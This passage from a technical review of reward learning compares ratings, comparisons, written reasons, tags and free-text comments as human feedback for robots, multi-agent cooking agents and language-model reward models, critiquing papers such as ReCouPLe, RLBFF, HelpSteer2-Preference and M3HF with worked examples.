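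Most of the gain comes from the rule that nothing except the reason may explain the choice. Without this rule, a model given clearance as the reason can still attribute the choice to speed. Removing the rule lowered average accuracy with two tasks and numerical input from 87.2% to 72.6%, close to the 71% of the shared model trained without reasons. RFP's weak results on the pick-up task also suggest that the rule matters.

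Extra comparisons were a poor substitute for reasons. On the pick-up task, the shared Bradley-Terry model's accuracy was 57% with 200 comparisons per task and 69% with 2,000, while strict ReCouPLe's was 73% and 91%. Not every comparison needed a reason, since strict ReCouPLe still reached 78% with reasons for only a quarter of them. Replacing the single sentence with 16 paraphrases, some of them negative ("smaller cube is not picked"), raised its accuracy from 82% to 87%.

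### Carrying reasons over to a new task

The language model gives a sentence the same vector in every task, so what the encoder learns about "lifts puck cleanly" in one task is available in another. Hwang and colleagues tested this with a simulated arm that moves a puck. They trained on pushing the puck, pushing it past a wall, and picking it up and placing it beyond a wall, with 2,000 comparisons for each task. They then tested on picking and placing with no wall. The simulator's reward is a sum of components, such as grip and progress towards the goal. In this experiment the reasons varied because a program drew each one at random, favouring the components on which the chosen clip had the greatest advantage.

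On the new task, the strict version predicted 66% of choices correctly and the loose version 63%, compared with 55% for both RFP and the shared Bradley-Terry model. Each test used 100 comparisons, so the lead is around ten correct answers. Both versions did slightly worse than the alternatives on one training task, pushing past a wall. Hwang and colleagues also report that policies trained on the new task succeeded up to twice as often as the baselines.

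Programs generated all of these choices and reasons, and in the cube tasks the stated reason was always the only cause of the choice. People's reasons will be vaguer and may not be the real causes of their choices.

### Tags and a second output

A simpler way to record a reason is to have people tick it on a list. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, October 2026) did this for a simulated off-road robot that has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. A person watched two clips with the same start, goal and obstacles, picked the better one, and ticked one or more tags such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness".

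One network learns from both answers. Its first layer turns the measurements at each time step, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, into an internal vector. From there the network has two outputs, or heads. The reward head gives a reward for each step, and the sum of these (discounted) enters the Bradley-Terry formula. The reason head takes the average of the internal vectors over the chosen clip and gives, for each tag, the probability that the person ticked it. The joint loss is

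loss = preference loss + α · reason loss + β · regularisation

with α = 0.2 and β = 0.001. The reason loss is a cross-entropy added up over the tags. For example, if the person ticked only "safe clearance" and the head gave the three tags probabilities of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, the reason loss is −ln 0.7 − ln 0.6 − ln 0.8 = 1.09. It adds 0.22 to the total. The regularisation term penalises large rewards and sudden changes from one step to the next.

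The tags influence the reward only through the layer that the two heads share. That layer has to retain information about obstacles for the network to predict "safe clearance", but the reward head doesn't have to use it. In principle, the network could predict every tag correctly and still base its reward on speed. ReCouPLe rules that out more directly by making the choice depend on the reason.

Nayak and colleagues trained the network on human answers to 350 queries, holding back a tenth for validation. They then froze it and added its reward to the environment reward with a fixed weight. With a weight of 0.2, the robot reached its goal in 77.5% of runs, against 67.5% with the environment reward alone. That comparison can't show what the tags contributed, because it changes everything at once. A separate experiment adds the parts of the loss one at a time:

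| Loss used for the human reward | Success, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Clearance, weight 0.1 | Clearance, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 66.7% | 65.0% | 1.82 | 1.78 |
| Preferences and tags | 73.3% | 68.3% | 1.90 | 2.01 |
| Preferences and regularisation | 75.0% | 81.7% | 1.80 | 2.05 |
| All three | 78.3% | 73.3% | 1.99 | 2.18 |

Preferences alone gave no improvement on the environment reward. Adding tags to them helped at both weights, but adding regularisation helped more and requires no input from the person. With regularisation, adding tags raised success by 3 points at one weight and lowered it by 8 at the other. These differences are fragile. The paper's means and spreads match what two batches of 30 runs per row would produce. If those were the runs, the 8 points amount to five runs out of 60.

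The best evidence for the tags is clearance, which was one of the things people could tick. It was greater with tags than without in all four pairings, although the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Three annotators also judged paired trajectories without knowing which policy had produced them. At a weight of 0.1, they favoured the policy trained on preferences alone 33% of the time and the one trained on preferences and tags 65% of the time, but regularisation without tags did just as well, at 68%.

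### Comments in place of comparisons

If the written reason carries most of the information, a designer might drop the comparison, as *From Words To Rewards* (Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi, 2026) does. A person watches one trajectory and writes a comment. A language model (GPT-4o in the main experiments) receives the comment, the trajectory and the positions of any landmarks, and returns a list of states labelled good or bad. The reward model learns from these labels. Unlike methods that have a language model write a reward formula, this one uses the language model only to produce training data.

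In the main experiment, an agent had to follow a hidden path across a small grid with furniture as landmarks. The reward model estimated the probability that each square was on the path, starting at 0.5. One good label raised a square's probability to 0.75, and a second raised it to 0.83. The 26 participants could see the path, and each agent received four pieces of feedback.

When participants got no advice on wording, their comments worked no better than comparisons (p = 0.55). They wrote things like "follow the gray path until you reach the star", which are useless to a language model that has no access to the path or the star. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues then gave other participants a short list of instructions, such as describing positions relative to the furniture and not mentioning earlier attempts. Their comments clearly worked better than comparisons (p = 0.002). After four of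 these comments, 25.5% of agents followed the path perfectly, compared with none of the agents trained on comparisons.

The first comment alone cut the error by 42%, more than correct labels for every square the agent had visited. A comment such as "go above the clock" can identify a good square the agent has never reached, while a judgment of a clip covers only what happened in that clip.

The other two experiments are weaker evidence because one of the paper's authors wrote the comments. In one, an agent had to turn a Rubik's Cube until an orange X appeared on the front. Ten comments were enough to teach it this, while ten comparisons produced no meaningful improvement. But the first comment stated that the goal was an orange X, which no comparison could have conveyed, and nearly all the later comments repeated it. The result shows that being able to state a goal is useful, but it is little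 evidence on whether an agent learns more from criticism of its behaviour than from a choice between clips.

### Principles for language models

Reward models for language models suffer from causal confusion too. They can score an answer highly just because it is long or agrees with the user. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) address this in the NVIDIA paper *RLBFF* ("reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback") by turning written feedback into principles that an answer either meets or doesn't, such as "clarity" or "accuracy of information". The method borrows yes-or-no rewards from training on checkable answers, but takes its criteria from people's comments.

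Wang, Zeng and colleagues started with an existing dataset of about 41,000 prompts, each with two answers and up to three paragraphs of human feedback on each answer. A language model listed the principles mentioned in each paragraph, quoted the supporting words, and marked each principle "yes", "no" or "partially". The researchers discarded principles whose supporting quotation did not match the feedback, and all those marked "partially". They then kept a principle only if every other annotator of the same answer had mentioned something similar. This last filter was by far the strictest. About 1.2 million principles were reduced to 100,000, or 33,000 after merging those with the same meaning. Three volunteers checked 126 of them, and the majority agreed with the extracted principle and its "yes" or "no" mark in 89% of cases.

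The reward model receives a prompt, one answer and one principle, and predicts "yes" or "no". The reward is

reward = ln P(yes) − ln P(no)

which is 0 when the model is undecided, 2.2 when it gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 at 0.99. There is no second answer to compare with, and anyone using the reward model can change the principle without retraining it.

This model scored 83.6% on RM-Bench and 76.3% on JudgeBench, two public tests of whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers. A Bradley-Terry model trained on comparisons of the same answers scored 78.5% and 68.9%. A slower version of the first model, which writes out its reasoning before each verdict, scored 86.2% on RM-Bench and 81.4% on JudgeBench, the best JudgeBench result at the time.

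The comparison favours the principles, however, because Wang, Zeng and colleagues chose a different one for each category of question. In the safety part of RM-Bench, they used "safety compliance" when the right response was to refuse and "compliance with prompt instructions" when it was to help. The principle therefore revealed which kind of case it was, information the Bradley-Terry model did not have. For JudgeBench's reasoning problems they used "ethical compliance", which is hard to justify except by its results. When they used "accuracy of information" for every category, the scores fell to 81.9% and 70.9%. These were still 3.4 and 2.0 points above the Bradley-Terry model's scores, but most of the gain on JudgeBench depended on picking the right principle for each category.

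They also built their own benchmark from 487 pairs in which one answer meets a given principle and the other does not. The principle-based model scored 91.6%, and the Bradley-Terry model, which was not told the principle, scored 89.5%. Evidently, most of these pairs contain one answer that is better overall, so the benchmark is a weak test of whether a model follows the principle it is given.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues tested whether better scores lead to a better policy by training the open model Qwen3-32B with the slower reward model. Its score on Arena Hard v2, a set of difficult user questions, rose from 44.0 to 55.6, while training with the Bradley-Terry model raised it only to 47.5. But the slower reward model generates reasoning before it judges and the Bradley-Terry model doesn't, so the principles may not account for the whole difference.

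Other researchers keep the whole written reason as a target. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) work with reward models that write a critique of two answers and then pick one. A model rewarded only for the right pick can guess it and write an unsound critique, so they also reward critiques that resemble a human one. They train a further model to estimate that reward where no human critique exists. *EnGRICH* (2026) also uses data in which a small part of the comparisons have critiques and the rest record only a choice. It extracts the main points of evaluation from the critiques and applies them to the remaining comparisons.

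### What each form of a reason loses

In the earlier kitchen example, the rater wrote that the other clip was better because the cooks split the work, while in this one red and blue both went for the onion and nobody got a plate.

ReCouPLe would turn all of this into one vector. It needs no list of possible reasons, and similar sentences should get similar vectors. But the vector mixes the division of work, the onion and the plate, so nobody can read off how much each one counts. It also doesn't record when the collision happened. The strict version treats every difference the person didn't mention as irrelevant. If the winning team also chopped faster, and the person cared about that but didn't mention it, training will discourage the model from rewarding it.

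With tags, the person might tick "coordination", if the designer included it in the list, but the tag would not record the details about the onion and the plate. Tags are quick to give and easy to read, and people can tick several, but they have the least direct connection to the reward.

The reason might become the principle "division of labour", with a "no" for this clip and a "yes" for the other. The principle stays in words, so a designer can inspect it, drop it or apply it to new behaviour. But the labels don't record degree, so two teams that both split the work get the same label even if one does it far better. A filter like the one in RLBFF would also delete the remark about the plate if only one of three annotators had made it, even though that annotator may have been the most observant.

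State labels, as Martín-Urcelay and colleagues use them, mark the steps where the red and blue cooks block each other as bad states and leave the rest of the clip unlabelled. But the labels don't indicate why those states are bad. The reward model has to infer whether the problem was the crowding, the onion or that corner of the kitchen. If the cooks only ever collide in front of the onion, the model may learn to penalize being near onions.

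## Combining ratings, comparisons and reasons in one reward

A person who has watched two clips can rate each, pick the better one and write down why. To learn from all three kinds of answer at once, an algorithm needs a single model of how each kind depends on what the person wants.

### Judgments as choices

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every judgment as a choice from a set of options, and assume that people choose an option more often the higher its reward. For each form of feedback, a designer has to specify two things. One is the set of options, which the person may never see written out. The other is a grounding function ψ, which links each option to a trajectory, because only trajectories have rewards. The probability that a person chooses option c is then

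P(c) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / (sum of exp(β · r(ψ(c′))) over all options c′)

where r is the total reward of a trajectory and β is a reliability coefficient. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person almost always chooses the best option. With two clips as the options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

If we know only that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by a certain amount on average, the exponential formula gives the probability distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit, meaning the one that requires the fewest further assumptions. A larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller β.

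The framework also covers feedback that doesn't look like a choice. When someone switches a robot off, the person's options are "off" and doing nothing, and Jeon and colleagues treat "off" as a trajectory where the robot stops and stays put. Pressing the switch therefore suggests that standing still is better than whatever the robot was about to do. For an instruction, the options are the sentences the person might have said, and each one stands for the trajectories that comply with it. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by standing still, but a person who wanted that would probably have said so. Written reasons also fit the framework, although Jeon and colleagues don't discuss them. The options are the reasons the person could have given, and "it kept clear of the chair" stands for the clips where that happens.

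Ratings fit the formula less well. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) treats the points on the rating scale as the options and grounds them all in the rated clip. All the options then have the same reward, so the formula makes a 1 as likely as a 10. In training, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues instead require the clip's total reward to match the rating. Another solution is to score each point by how well it fits the clip. The class probabilities in White and colleagues' rating-based method already have this form, with their k in place of β.

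### Three judgments of one clip

To combine several judgments, Jeon and colleagues multiply their probabilities and give each its own β. For one comparison, one rating and one reason, this is

P(all three | r) = P(comparison | r, β₁) × P(rating | r, β₂) × P(reason | r, β₃)

Bayes' rule then raises the probability of the rewards that make the answers likely and lowers the others.

Suppose the reward for the robot that crosses a room depends on either speed or clearance from the furniture, and the two possibilities start out equally likely. In a new pair of clips, A is slightly faster than B and stays much further from the furniture. The person picks A, rates it 4 out of 5 and writes "it kept clear of the chair". The probabilities in the two middle columns are made up.

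| Answer | Probability if speed matters | Probability if clearance matters | Belief in clearance after this answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks A | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.54 |
| Rates A 4 out of 5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.58 |
| "It kept clear of the chair" | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.92 |

The first two answers multiply the odds on clearance by 0.7/0.6 and 0.6/0.5, which gives 1.4 to 1. The reason then multiplies them by 8, which gives 11.2 to 1.

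A more careful judge would hardly make the comparison more useful. With β = 1, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7 correspond to reward gaps of 0.41 and 0.85 between the clips. A judge who answers at random provides no evidence, and neither does one who never makes a mistake, because that judge picks A under both hypotheses. For values of β between these extremes, this comparison never shifts the odds by more than a factor of about 1.22. A better pair of clips would help far more. If one clip is fast but close to the furniture and the other is slow but clear of it, as in the earlier table of reward models, a single choice shifts the odds by a factor of about 7, nearly as much as the reason does. The reason is so valuable here partly because the original clips do little to distinguish the two hypotheses.

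### When a reason repeats the choice

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the judgments are independent given the reward. This means that if we already knew what the person wants, learning which clip they chose would not help us predict the reason they will give. This is rarely true of one person's answers about the same two clips.

Suppose the person writes only "A is better than B". This adds no information to the choice, but a program that treats the sentence as a second comparison multiplies the odds by 7/6 again. For one pair the error is small, since belief in clearance rises to 0.58 instead of 0.54, but it grows over many pairs. Twenty such comparisons give odds of 22 to 1, and counting each of them twice gives 476 to 1. The program is then far too certain and will need a lot of contrary evidence before it changes its conclusion.

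The correct calculation uses the probability of the reason given the choice:

P(choice and reason | r) = P(choice | r) × P(reason | choice, r)

Once the person has picked A, a bare restatement of that choice is equally likely under both hypotheses, so it doesn't change the odds. For "it kept clear of the chair", the 0.1 and 0.8 must also be probabilities among people who picked A. A near-collision is easy to notice, so people who care mostly about speed may mention the chair too. If half of them do, the 0.1 becomes 0.5 and the final belief in clearance drops from 0.92 to 0.69. A designer can't know these probabilities without data on how people explain their choices.

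Jeon and colleagues avoid the problem in their demonstration of combined feedback by treating every answer as free of error. Each answer rules out the rewards that contradict it, and repeating an answer rules out nothing more. They start with 1,371 candidate rewards for a robot arm that has to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table. A reward formula that works in two training settings rules out many candidates, but some of the rest still produce bad movements in two other settings. After one improved trajectory and one comparison, all the remaining candidates lead to the right movement in all four settings. But because answers are treated as error-free, a single wrong one can permanently rule out the right reward.

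Some methods deliberately use one judgment in two forms. *Remedy-R* (2025) trains a language model to score translations, using pairs that people have scored from 0 to 100. The model earns a reward of 1 if its scores put the two translations in the same order as the human scores, plus a second reward for being close to those scores. The second reward is useful because it makes a sparse signal denser, but both rewards come from the same human judgment.

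### Six kinds of simulated feedback

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues tested whether several forms of feedback work better together in simulated environments. They used six types:

- ratings of a clip from 1 to 10
- comparisons of two clips
- demonstrations by an expert
- corrections, in which an expert improves on a given clip
- descriptions, which give a score to a group of similar states and actions
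- descriptive preferences, which compare two such groups

A program generated all the feedback without human input, and none of the feedback types involves written reasons. For ratings, the program divided the range of clip returns into ten equal bands. For comparisons, it chose the clip with the higher return and left out nearly equal pairs. For demonstrations and corrections, it restarted the simulator at the beginning of a clip and let a trained expert agent take over. For descriptions, it clustered similar steps and gave each cluster its average true reward.

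Metz, Geiszl and colleagues trained a separate reward model on about 10,000 items of each feedback type, then trained agents on each reward model in ten environments, including walking robots, a robot arm and motorway driving. Other feedback types often matched or beat comparisons. The two descriptive types generally gave the best results, though demonstrations were best for a swimming robot. But the descriptive types supplied thousands of direct readings of the true reward for individual steps, which no human judge could provide, so the reward model did not have to infer which steps in a clip earned the reward.

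They combined the types by averaging the six reward models' predictions, either equally or with more weight on the more certain models. On a running robot, the combination matched the best single type. On a two-legged walker, it did no better than the single types did on average, and sometimes worse. Including a weak type may be one cause. In preliminary runs on the running robot, with a slightly different method and five types, corrections were the weakest type. Every pair of types without corrections beat both of its members, while combinations that included them did less well.

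Jeon and colleagues' rule multiplies probabilities to look for a single reward that explains all the judgments, so a thousand clear comparisons outweigh a few doubtful ratings. With equal averaging, a poor reward model still contributes a sixth of the total, however weak its evidence was. A reward model that happens to produce large numbers also dominates the average unless someone rescales it, as Metz, Geiszl and colleagues did in the preliminary runs. Weighting by certainty helps only if the reward models are less certain where they are wrong, and the researchers suspect that theirs were not always.

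The mixed result is therefore stronger evidence about averaging than about combined feedback. The main argument for combining is that people's ratings and comparisons have different faults, which might offset each other. The result can't settle this, because a program derived all six types of feedback from the same reward, so any such faults would have to be built in by the researchers.

### Ratings, preferences and justifications for the same answers

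*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset for language models in which people gave ratings, comparisons and written reasons on the same material. Annotators read a prompt and two answers, then rated each answer on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other qualities. Next, they marked which answer was better, and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both answers as invalid, but they could not call a tie. Finally, they wrote a justification.

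Three to five people judged most pairs. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues kept the three most similar preferences for each pair, then dropped pairs where those three still differed widely or averaged out to no preference. That left 7,118 pairs. Agreement between annotators rose from 0.49 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement, partly because the procedure removes disagreement by design.

The difference between two answers' helpfulness ratings has a correlation of 0.90 with the preference between them, so multiplying ratings and preferences as independent evidence would count much of it twice. But the preferences do add information, since 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings still showed a consistent preference. Some of these preferences may reflect the guidelines, which told annotators to prefer the shorter answer when everything else was equal, more than a finer sense of quality.

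Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained reward models on each form, all starting from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The regression model learns to predict the helpfulness rating. For the preferences, they used the Bradley-Terry loss and two variants that account for the strength of the preference, m, which is 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better". The margin variant requires the chosen answer's reward to be higher by about m. The scaled variant multiplies the ordinary loss by m. Suppose an annotator marked an answer as much better and the model scores it 1 point higher than the other. The ordinary loss is 0.31, the scaled loss 0.94 and the margin loss 2.13, so the margin variant penalizes the model heavily even though it ranked the answers correctly.

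They tested the models on RewardBench, a public set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model should score the better of two answers higher.

| Training data and method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings (regression on helpfulness) | 93.0 |
| Preferences, ordinary Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Preferences, margin variant | 91.5 |
| Preferences, scaled variant | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then preferences (scaled) | 93.7 |
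| Ratings first, then pairs derived from the ratings (scaled) | 92.9 |
| Preferences first (scaled), then ratings | 92.2 |

Ratings and preferences did about equally well once the loss accounted for preference strength. The best method trained on the ratings first, then used the resulting network as the starting point for training on the preferences. Extending the weight changes from the second stage further in the same direction raised the score to 94.1, the highest of more than 140 models on the public leaderboard on 1 October 2024. In the control, shown in the row with derived pairs, the second stage used pairs calculated from the ratings and gave no gain, so the gain came from the new judgments and not from training in two stages.

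The 0.7-point gain is small, equivalent to about 20 tasks if every task counted equally. The researchers also picked each model's best checkpoint by its score on the same benchmark. They found 42 training prompts that shared wording with test prompts, and without those the combined model scored 93.3. Cleaning the data mattered at least as much as combining the signals, because leaving in the pairs with wide disagreement lowered the score by a full point.

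There is stronger evidence that people should compare answers directly, rather than have comparisons derived from their ratings. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues also trained language models with direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the policy from comparisons without a separate reward model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where another language model judges the answers, the policy trained on comparisons people made directly scored 40.4, and the one trained on pairs derived from ratings scored 32.6. The starting model scored 38.1, so training on the derived pairs made it worse.

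Combining the forms can also erase the absolute scale that ratings provide. The regression model's scores stay roughly between 0 and 4 and keep the meaning of the original scale, so a designer can use them to discard every answer that scores below 2. The best combined model lost this scale in its second stage of training. Its scores on RewardBench ran from −33.5 to 2.7, and they only make sense when compared with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

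The justifications didn't help. A model trained to read both answers, write a justification and then name the better one scored 88.1, while the same kind of model trained to name the better answer without a justification scored 90.0. Both did much worse than the models that give each answer a score. Training on up to three justifications per pair instead of one did raise the first model's score, from 86.1 to 88.1.

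One likely explanation is that the justifications mostly repeated what the ratings already recorded. A language model classified 78% of them as discussing helpfulness and 61% as discussing correctness, and annotators had just rated both. Annotators also received little guidance on writing justifications, and only about half of the sentences stating the preference included the word "because". Wang, Bukharin and colleagues caution that a larger dataset or more structured justifications could change the result.

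The experiment also tests only one use of reasons, having the reward model imitate them. Reasons could still be useful for deciding which features the reward should depend on, which is how ReCouPLe uses them with robots. NVIDIA's later RLBFF method got better results, which changes the conclusion about written feedback but not the finding about ratings and preferences.

### Which form to ask for first

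A natural plan is to use ratings to screen the clips, comparisons to separate clips with the same rating, and reasons to explain a few of the comparisons. Suppose there are 100 clips, which form 4,950 pairs, and one person's ratings divide them evenly into five classes. If the ratings are right, they give the order of 4,000 pairs, and only 190 of the remaining 950 are in the top class. At the pace White and colleagues measured, 100 ratings take about 7 minutes and 190 comparisons about 22, while comparing all 4,950 pairs would take nearly nine and a half hours. No reward model needs every pair, so the real saving is smaller. Since ratings contain errors, it is wise to compare some clips from neighbouring classes as well.

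Comparisons seem better suited to the second step because they can distinguish answers that get the same rating, as the HelpSteer2 preferences did. Comparing answers can also help automated judges. In *TrustRoboReward* (2026), a reward model for robots agreed better with human ratings when it compared two candidates (correlation 0.55) than when it scored them one at a time (0.42).

Jeon and colleagues' formula is a product, so the order of the answers doesn't change its result once they have all been collected. Order does matter during collection, because early answers determine which questions are worth asking next. It may also influence later answers. An annotator who has just rated two responses 4 and 3 may feel bound to prefer the first, which could account for part of the 0.90 correlation in HelpSteer2-Preference. The low score for training on preferences first can't be used to test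 this, because every annotator rated before comparing. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues attribute that score to a mismatch of scales, because a network whose outputs range from about −35 to 5 makes very large errors when it first has to predict ratings from 0 to 4.

Jeon and colleagues suggest choosing the form of each question by how much information the answer should provide, and their rule can also account for how much of the person's time a question takes. They tested this with demonstrations and comparisons in simulated grid worlds. Demonstrations were the better choice at first, when little was known about the reward, and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning. Using both led to better behaviour than demonstrations alone and took fewer questions than comparisons alone. This supports starting with a broad form of feedback and moving to a precise one. But the simulated person made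 no mistakes, and the test didn't include ratings or reasons.

For the robot in the room, the same rule would mean asking for reasons earlier. The comparison provides about 0.008 bits on average, where one bit settles a question that starts at even odds. Asking whether the reason was the chair or something else provides about 0.40 bits, some fifty times as much. These figures come from made-up probabilities that favour the reason. Writing a reason also takes longer than clicking on a clip (the HelpSteer2 justifications averaged about 100 words), but probably not fifty times longer. It makes sense to ask for reasons with the first few comparisons if the designer doesn't yet know which features matter, but they can come later if the features are known and only the ranking is in doubt.

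People might also choose which form of feedback to give, and Jeon and colleagues point out that this choice is informative too. Someone who switches a robot off when they could have corrected its path probably thinks stopping was the better response. Similarly, an annotator who writes an optional reason may have noticed something that a click would not convey.

No published study appears to have used a language model to convert human ratings, comparisons and reasons together into shaping rewards. HelpSteer2-Preference has all three forms, but it fitted reward models to them and had no environment reward to add them to. Converting all three into shaping rewards would raise the double-counting problem again. In the kitchen clip, the rating of 2 out of 5, the lost comparison and the remark about the onion may all be due to one collision between the red and blue cooks. If a language model writes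 a penalty of 5 for each judgment, every collision subtracts 15 from the reward, more than the 10 the team gets for chopping a vegetable, and the cooks may learn to avoid the onion.

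## Several rounds of comments converted by a language model

Wang and colleagues built M3HF ("Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Multi-phase Human Feedback of Mixed Quality") for the kitchen with three cooks. It turns free-text comments into shaping rewards. A person watches the cooks and writes down what they should do differently, without rating or comparing anything. A training run includes at most five comments, so each one affects a lot of training, and M3HF has a rule for reducing the influence of bad ones.

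### From a comment to a formula

Training runs in rounds of 200 iterations. Each iteration has 25 episodes of up to 200 steps, so the cooks can take up to a million steps between comments. Training then pauses while a person watches a video of the current policies playing a few episodes and types a comment. Wang and colleagues give the example "I think the red chef needs to be responsible for getting the onion".

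A language model, GPT-4o, processes the comment in two steps. It first identifies which cooks the comment is for. The prompt contains the comment, the number of cooks and each cook's colour. GPT-4o returns separate advice for each cook the person mentioned, plus any advice that applies to all of them. In this case, only the red cook gets advice.

GPT-4o then chooses a reward template and fills in its blanks. The prompt offers these:

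- a penalty equal to the distance between two things, such as a cook and a vegetable
- a reward for a particular action, such as chopping
- a reward for reaching a particular state, such as holding an item
- a penalty for the time taken
- a combination of the above

For the onion comment, GPT-4o picks the distance template and returns one line of code that computes

reward = −√((x_cook − x_onion)² + (y_cook − y_onion)²)

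If the red cook is three columns and four rows from the onion, it gets −5 for that time step. If it is one row closer, it gets −4.2. The environment gives no reward for approaching an onion, so this term guides the red cook toward the onion long before the team has delivered a salad.

The templates make the new rewards easy to read, but GPT-4o can fill them in wrongly. Wang and colleagues call the red cook agent 1 in their main text, but in their prompt agent 1 is green, agent 2 is rose and agent 3 is blue, and the sample answer numbers the cooks from 0. Mixing up these numberings would send the wrong cook after the onion, and nobody in M3HF checks the finished formula against the comment. A correctly filled template can also change which policy is best.

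### How the weights move

Each cook has its own pool of reward terms, which at first contains only the environment reward. The new formula joins the pool, and the cook trains on a weighted sum of all the terms. Number the terms from 1 (the oldest) to M (the newest). The weights then change as follows:

1. The new term gets a weight of 1/M.
2. Every older term m has its weight multiplied by α^(M − m), where α is a decay factor between 0 and 1.
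3. All the weights are divided by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
4. If the return under the environment reward has risen since the previous round, the newest term's weight goes up by a fixed step β. Otherwise it goes down by β, but never below zero.

Wang and colleagues don't publish their values for α and β, so the table uses an assumed decay of 0.9 and step of 0.1. It shows how a cook's weights change over two comments.

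| Stage | Environment reward | First comment's term | Second comment's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| First comment added | 1.00 | 0.50 | |
| After decay | 0.90 | 0.50 | |
| Divided by the sum | 0.64 | 0.36 | |
| Return rises: after the check | 0.64 | 0.46 | |
| Return rises: second comment added, after decay | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Return rises: divided by the sum | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Return falls: after the check | 0.64 | 0.26 | |
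| Return falls: second comment added, after decay | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Return falls: divided by the sum | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.31 |

The environment reward is the oldest term, so it decays fastest. When the second comment arrives, the environment reward's weight is multiplied by 0.81 and the first comment's by 0.9. If five comments in a row raise the return, the environment reward's share falls from 1 to 0.64, 0.41, 0.26, 0.16 and finally 0.10. Knox and Stone did the opposite and faded out the human signal. (In one part of their analysis, Wang and colleagues number the environment reward 0 instead of 1. The decay rule starts at term 1, so under that numbering it would leave the environment reward alone.)

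A term's weight is also a poor guide to its influence, because the terms differ in scale and M3HF doesn't rescale them to make their weights comparable. If the red cook stays an average of three cells from the onion for 60 steps, the distance penalty, at a weight of 0.36, adds up to about −64 before discounting. Delivering the salad earns 200, which is worth about 129 at a weight of 0.64. The penalty is half as large as the reward for the whole task, although it concerns only one ingredient.

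The published algorithm also runs the check too early, straight after the new term joins the pool. The check requires the return of a policy trained on that term, and no such policy exists yet. In practice, the check has to wait until the next round of training ends, by which time the cooks may have taken a million steps with a bad term at its full starting weight.

The check also doesn't show whether the comment caused the change in return, since cooks often improve just by training longer. When Wang and colleagues trained cooks without any comments in one of their kitchens, the average return was 19.2 after 400 iterations, 23.1 after 600, 23.2 after 800 and 27.4 after 1,000. It rose every time, so a comment that had no effect would probably have passed each check and gained weight. Because the cooks share one environment reward, the weights of both new terms also rise or fall together,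 even when a comment gives good advice for red and bad advice for blue.

### Results in three kitchens and on a football pitch

Wang and colleagues tested M3HF in three kitchens. Kitchen A is open, kitchen B has a partition that forces the cooks on each side to cooperate, and kitchen C has less room to move than A. In each kitchen, the cooks had to make either a salad of lettuce and tomato or one that also contained onion.

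Three baselines learned from the environment reward alone. In IPPO, each cook trains its own policy independently. In MAPPO, the cooks share one policy, and training uses an estimate of future return based on information from all of them. The third is the average of the two best methods from Xiao and colleagues' work on macro-actions. M3HF also trains with IPPO, so the comparison with IPPO shows most directly what the comments add. Over three training runs per setting, M3HF had the highest average return in all six combinations of kitchen and salad. With the simpler salad, it reached its best performance in fewer than five rounds.

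To find out which parts of the method matter, Wang and colleagues removed some of them in kitchen B with the three-vegetable salad.

| Version | Average return |
|---|---|
| IPPO without comments, after 1,000 iterations | 27.4 ± 4.9 |
| One comment, at the start of training | 43.1 ± 10.3 |
| Comments turned into rewards without parsing or reweighting | 45.3 ± 5.2 |
| Comments parsed by GPT-4o, without reweighting | 68.7 ± 4.1 |
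| Full M3HF | 102.7 ± 10.8 |

Parsing the comments adds about 23 points, and reweighting the terms adds another 34. Both gains are large compared with the variation between runs. Wang and colleagues say the parsing-only version lacked the adjustment for performance, but they don't say whether it kept the decay, so the second gain might come from the adjustment, the decay, or both.

Another table lists M3HF's return on the same task as 164.8 ± 1.2 after 400 iterations, with no later values. Wang and colleagues don't explain why this differs from 102.7. Perhaps 102.7 is an average over all of training and 164.8 is the return at one point in it. If an episode earns 224 when the cooks deliver the salad and 10 when they only chop the vegetables, as in the earlier examples, they deliver in about 43% of episodes at a return of 102.7 and about 72% at 164.8.

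The difference matters because the table with the higher figure also includes rewards that the researchers wrote by hand before training. They combined these with IRAT, a method that trains agents on individual rewards alongside the team's. With the simplest one, which rewards a cook for picking up or chopping any ingredient, IRAT reached 94.9 ± 10.7 by the end of training. If M3HF's final result is 102.7, a reward that takes a minute to write works nearly as well as several comments and a language model, but if it is 164.8, M3HF does much better. The other two hand-written rewards, which were meant to encourage closer coordination, ended at around 34.

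The two conflicting penalties for a wrong delivery add to the uncertainty. Three wrong deliveries in an episode would subtract 150 points under one penalty and 15 under the other, so quite different teams could have the same average return.

Wang and colleagues also tried M3HF on Google Research Football, a simulated football game, where it controlled a team of five against the built-in opponent at its hardest setting. A match lasts 3,000 steps. The person usually watched one minute of video, which covered the first 20 minutes of the match, and gave advice such as "agents should run into space". M3HF beat the comparison methods on most measures, including win rate. Another measure was the total distance the players moved, but a team just rewarded for running into space will score well on that even if the running achieves nothing, so the win rate is better evidence. The test shows that the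 method can work outside kitchens, though football also has an environment reward for the check to use.

### One comment or several

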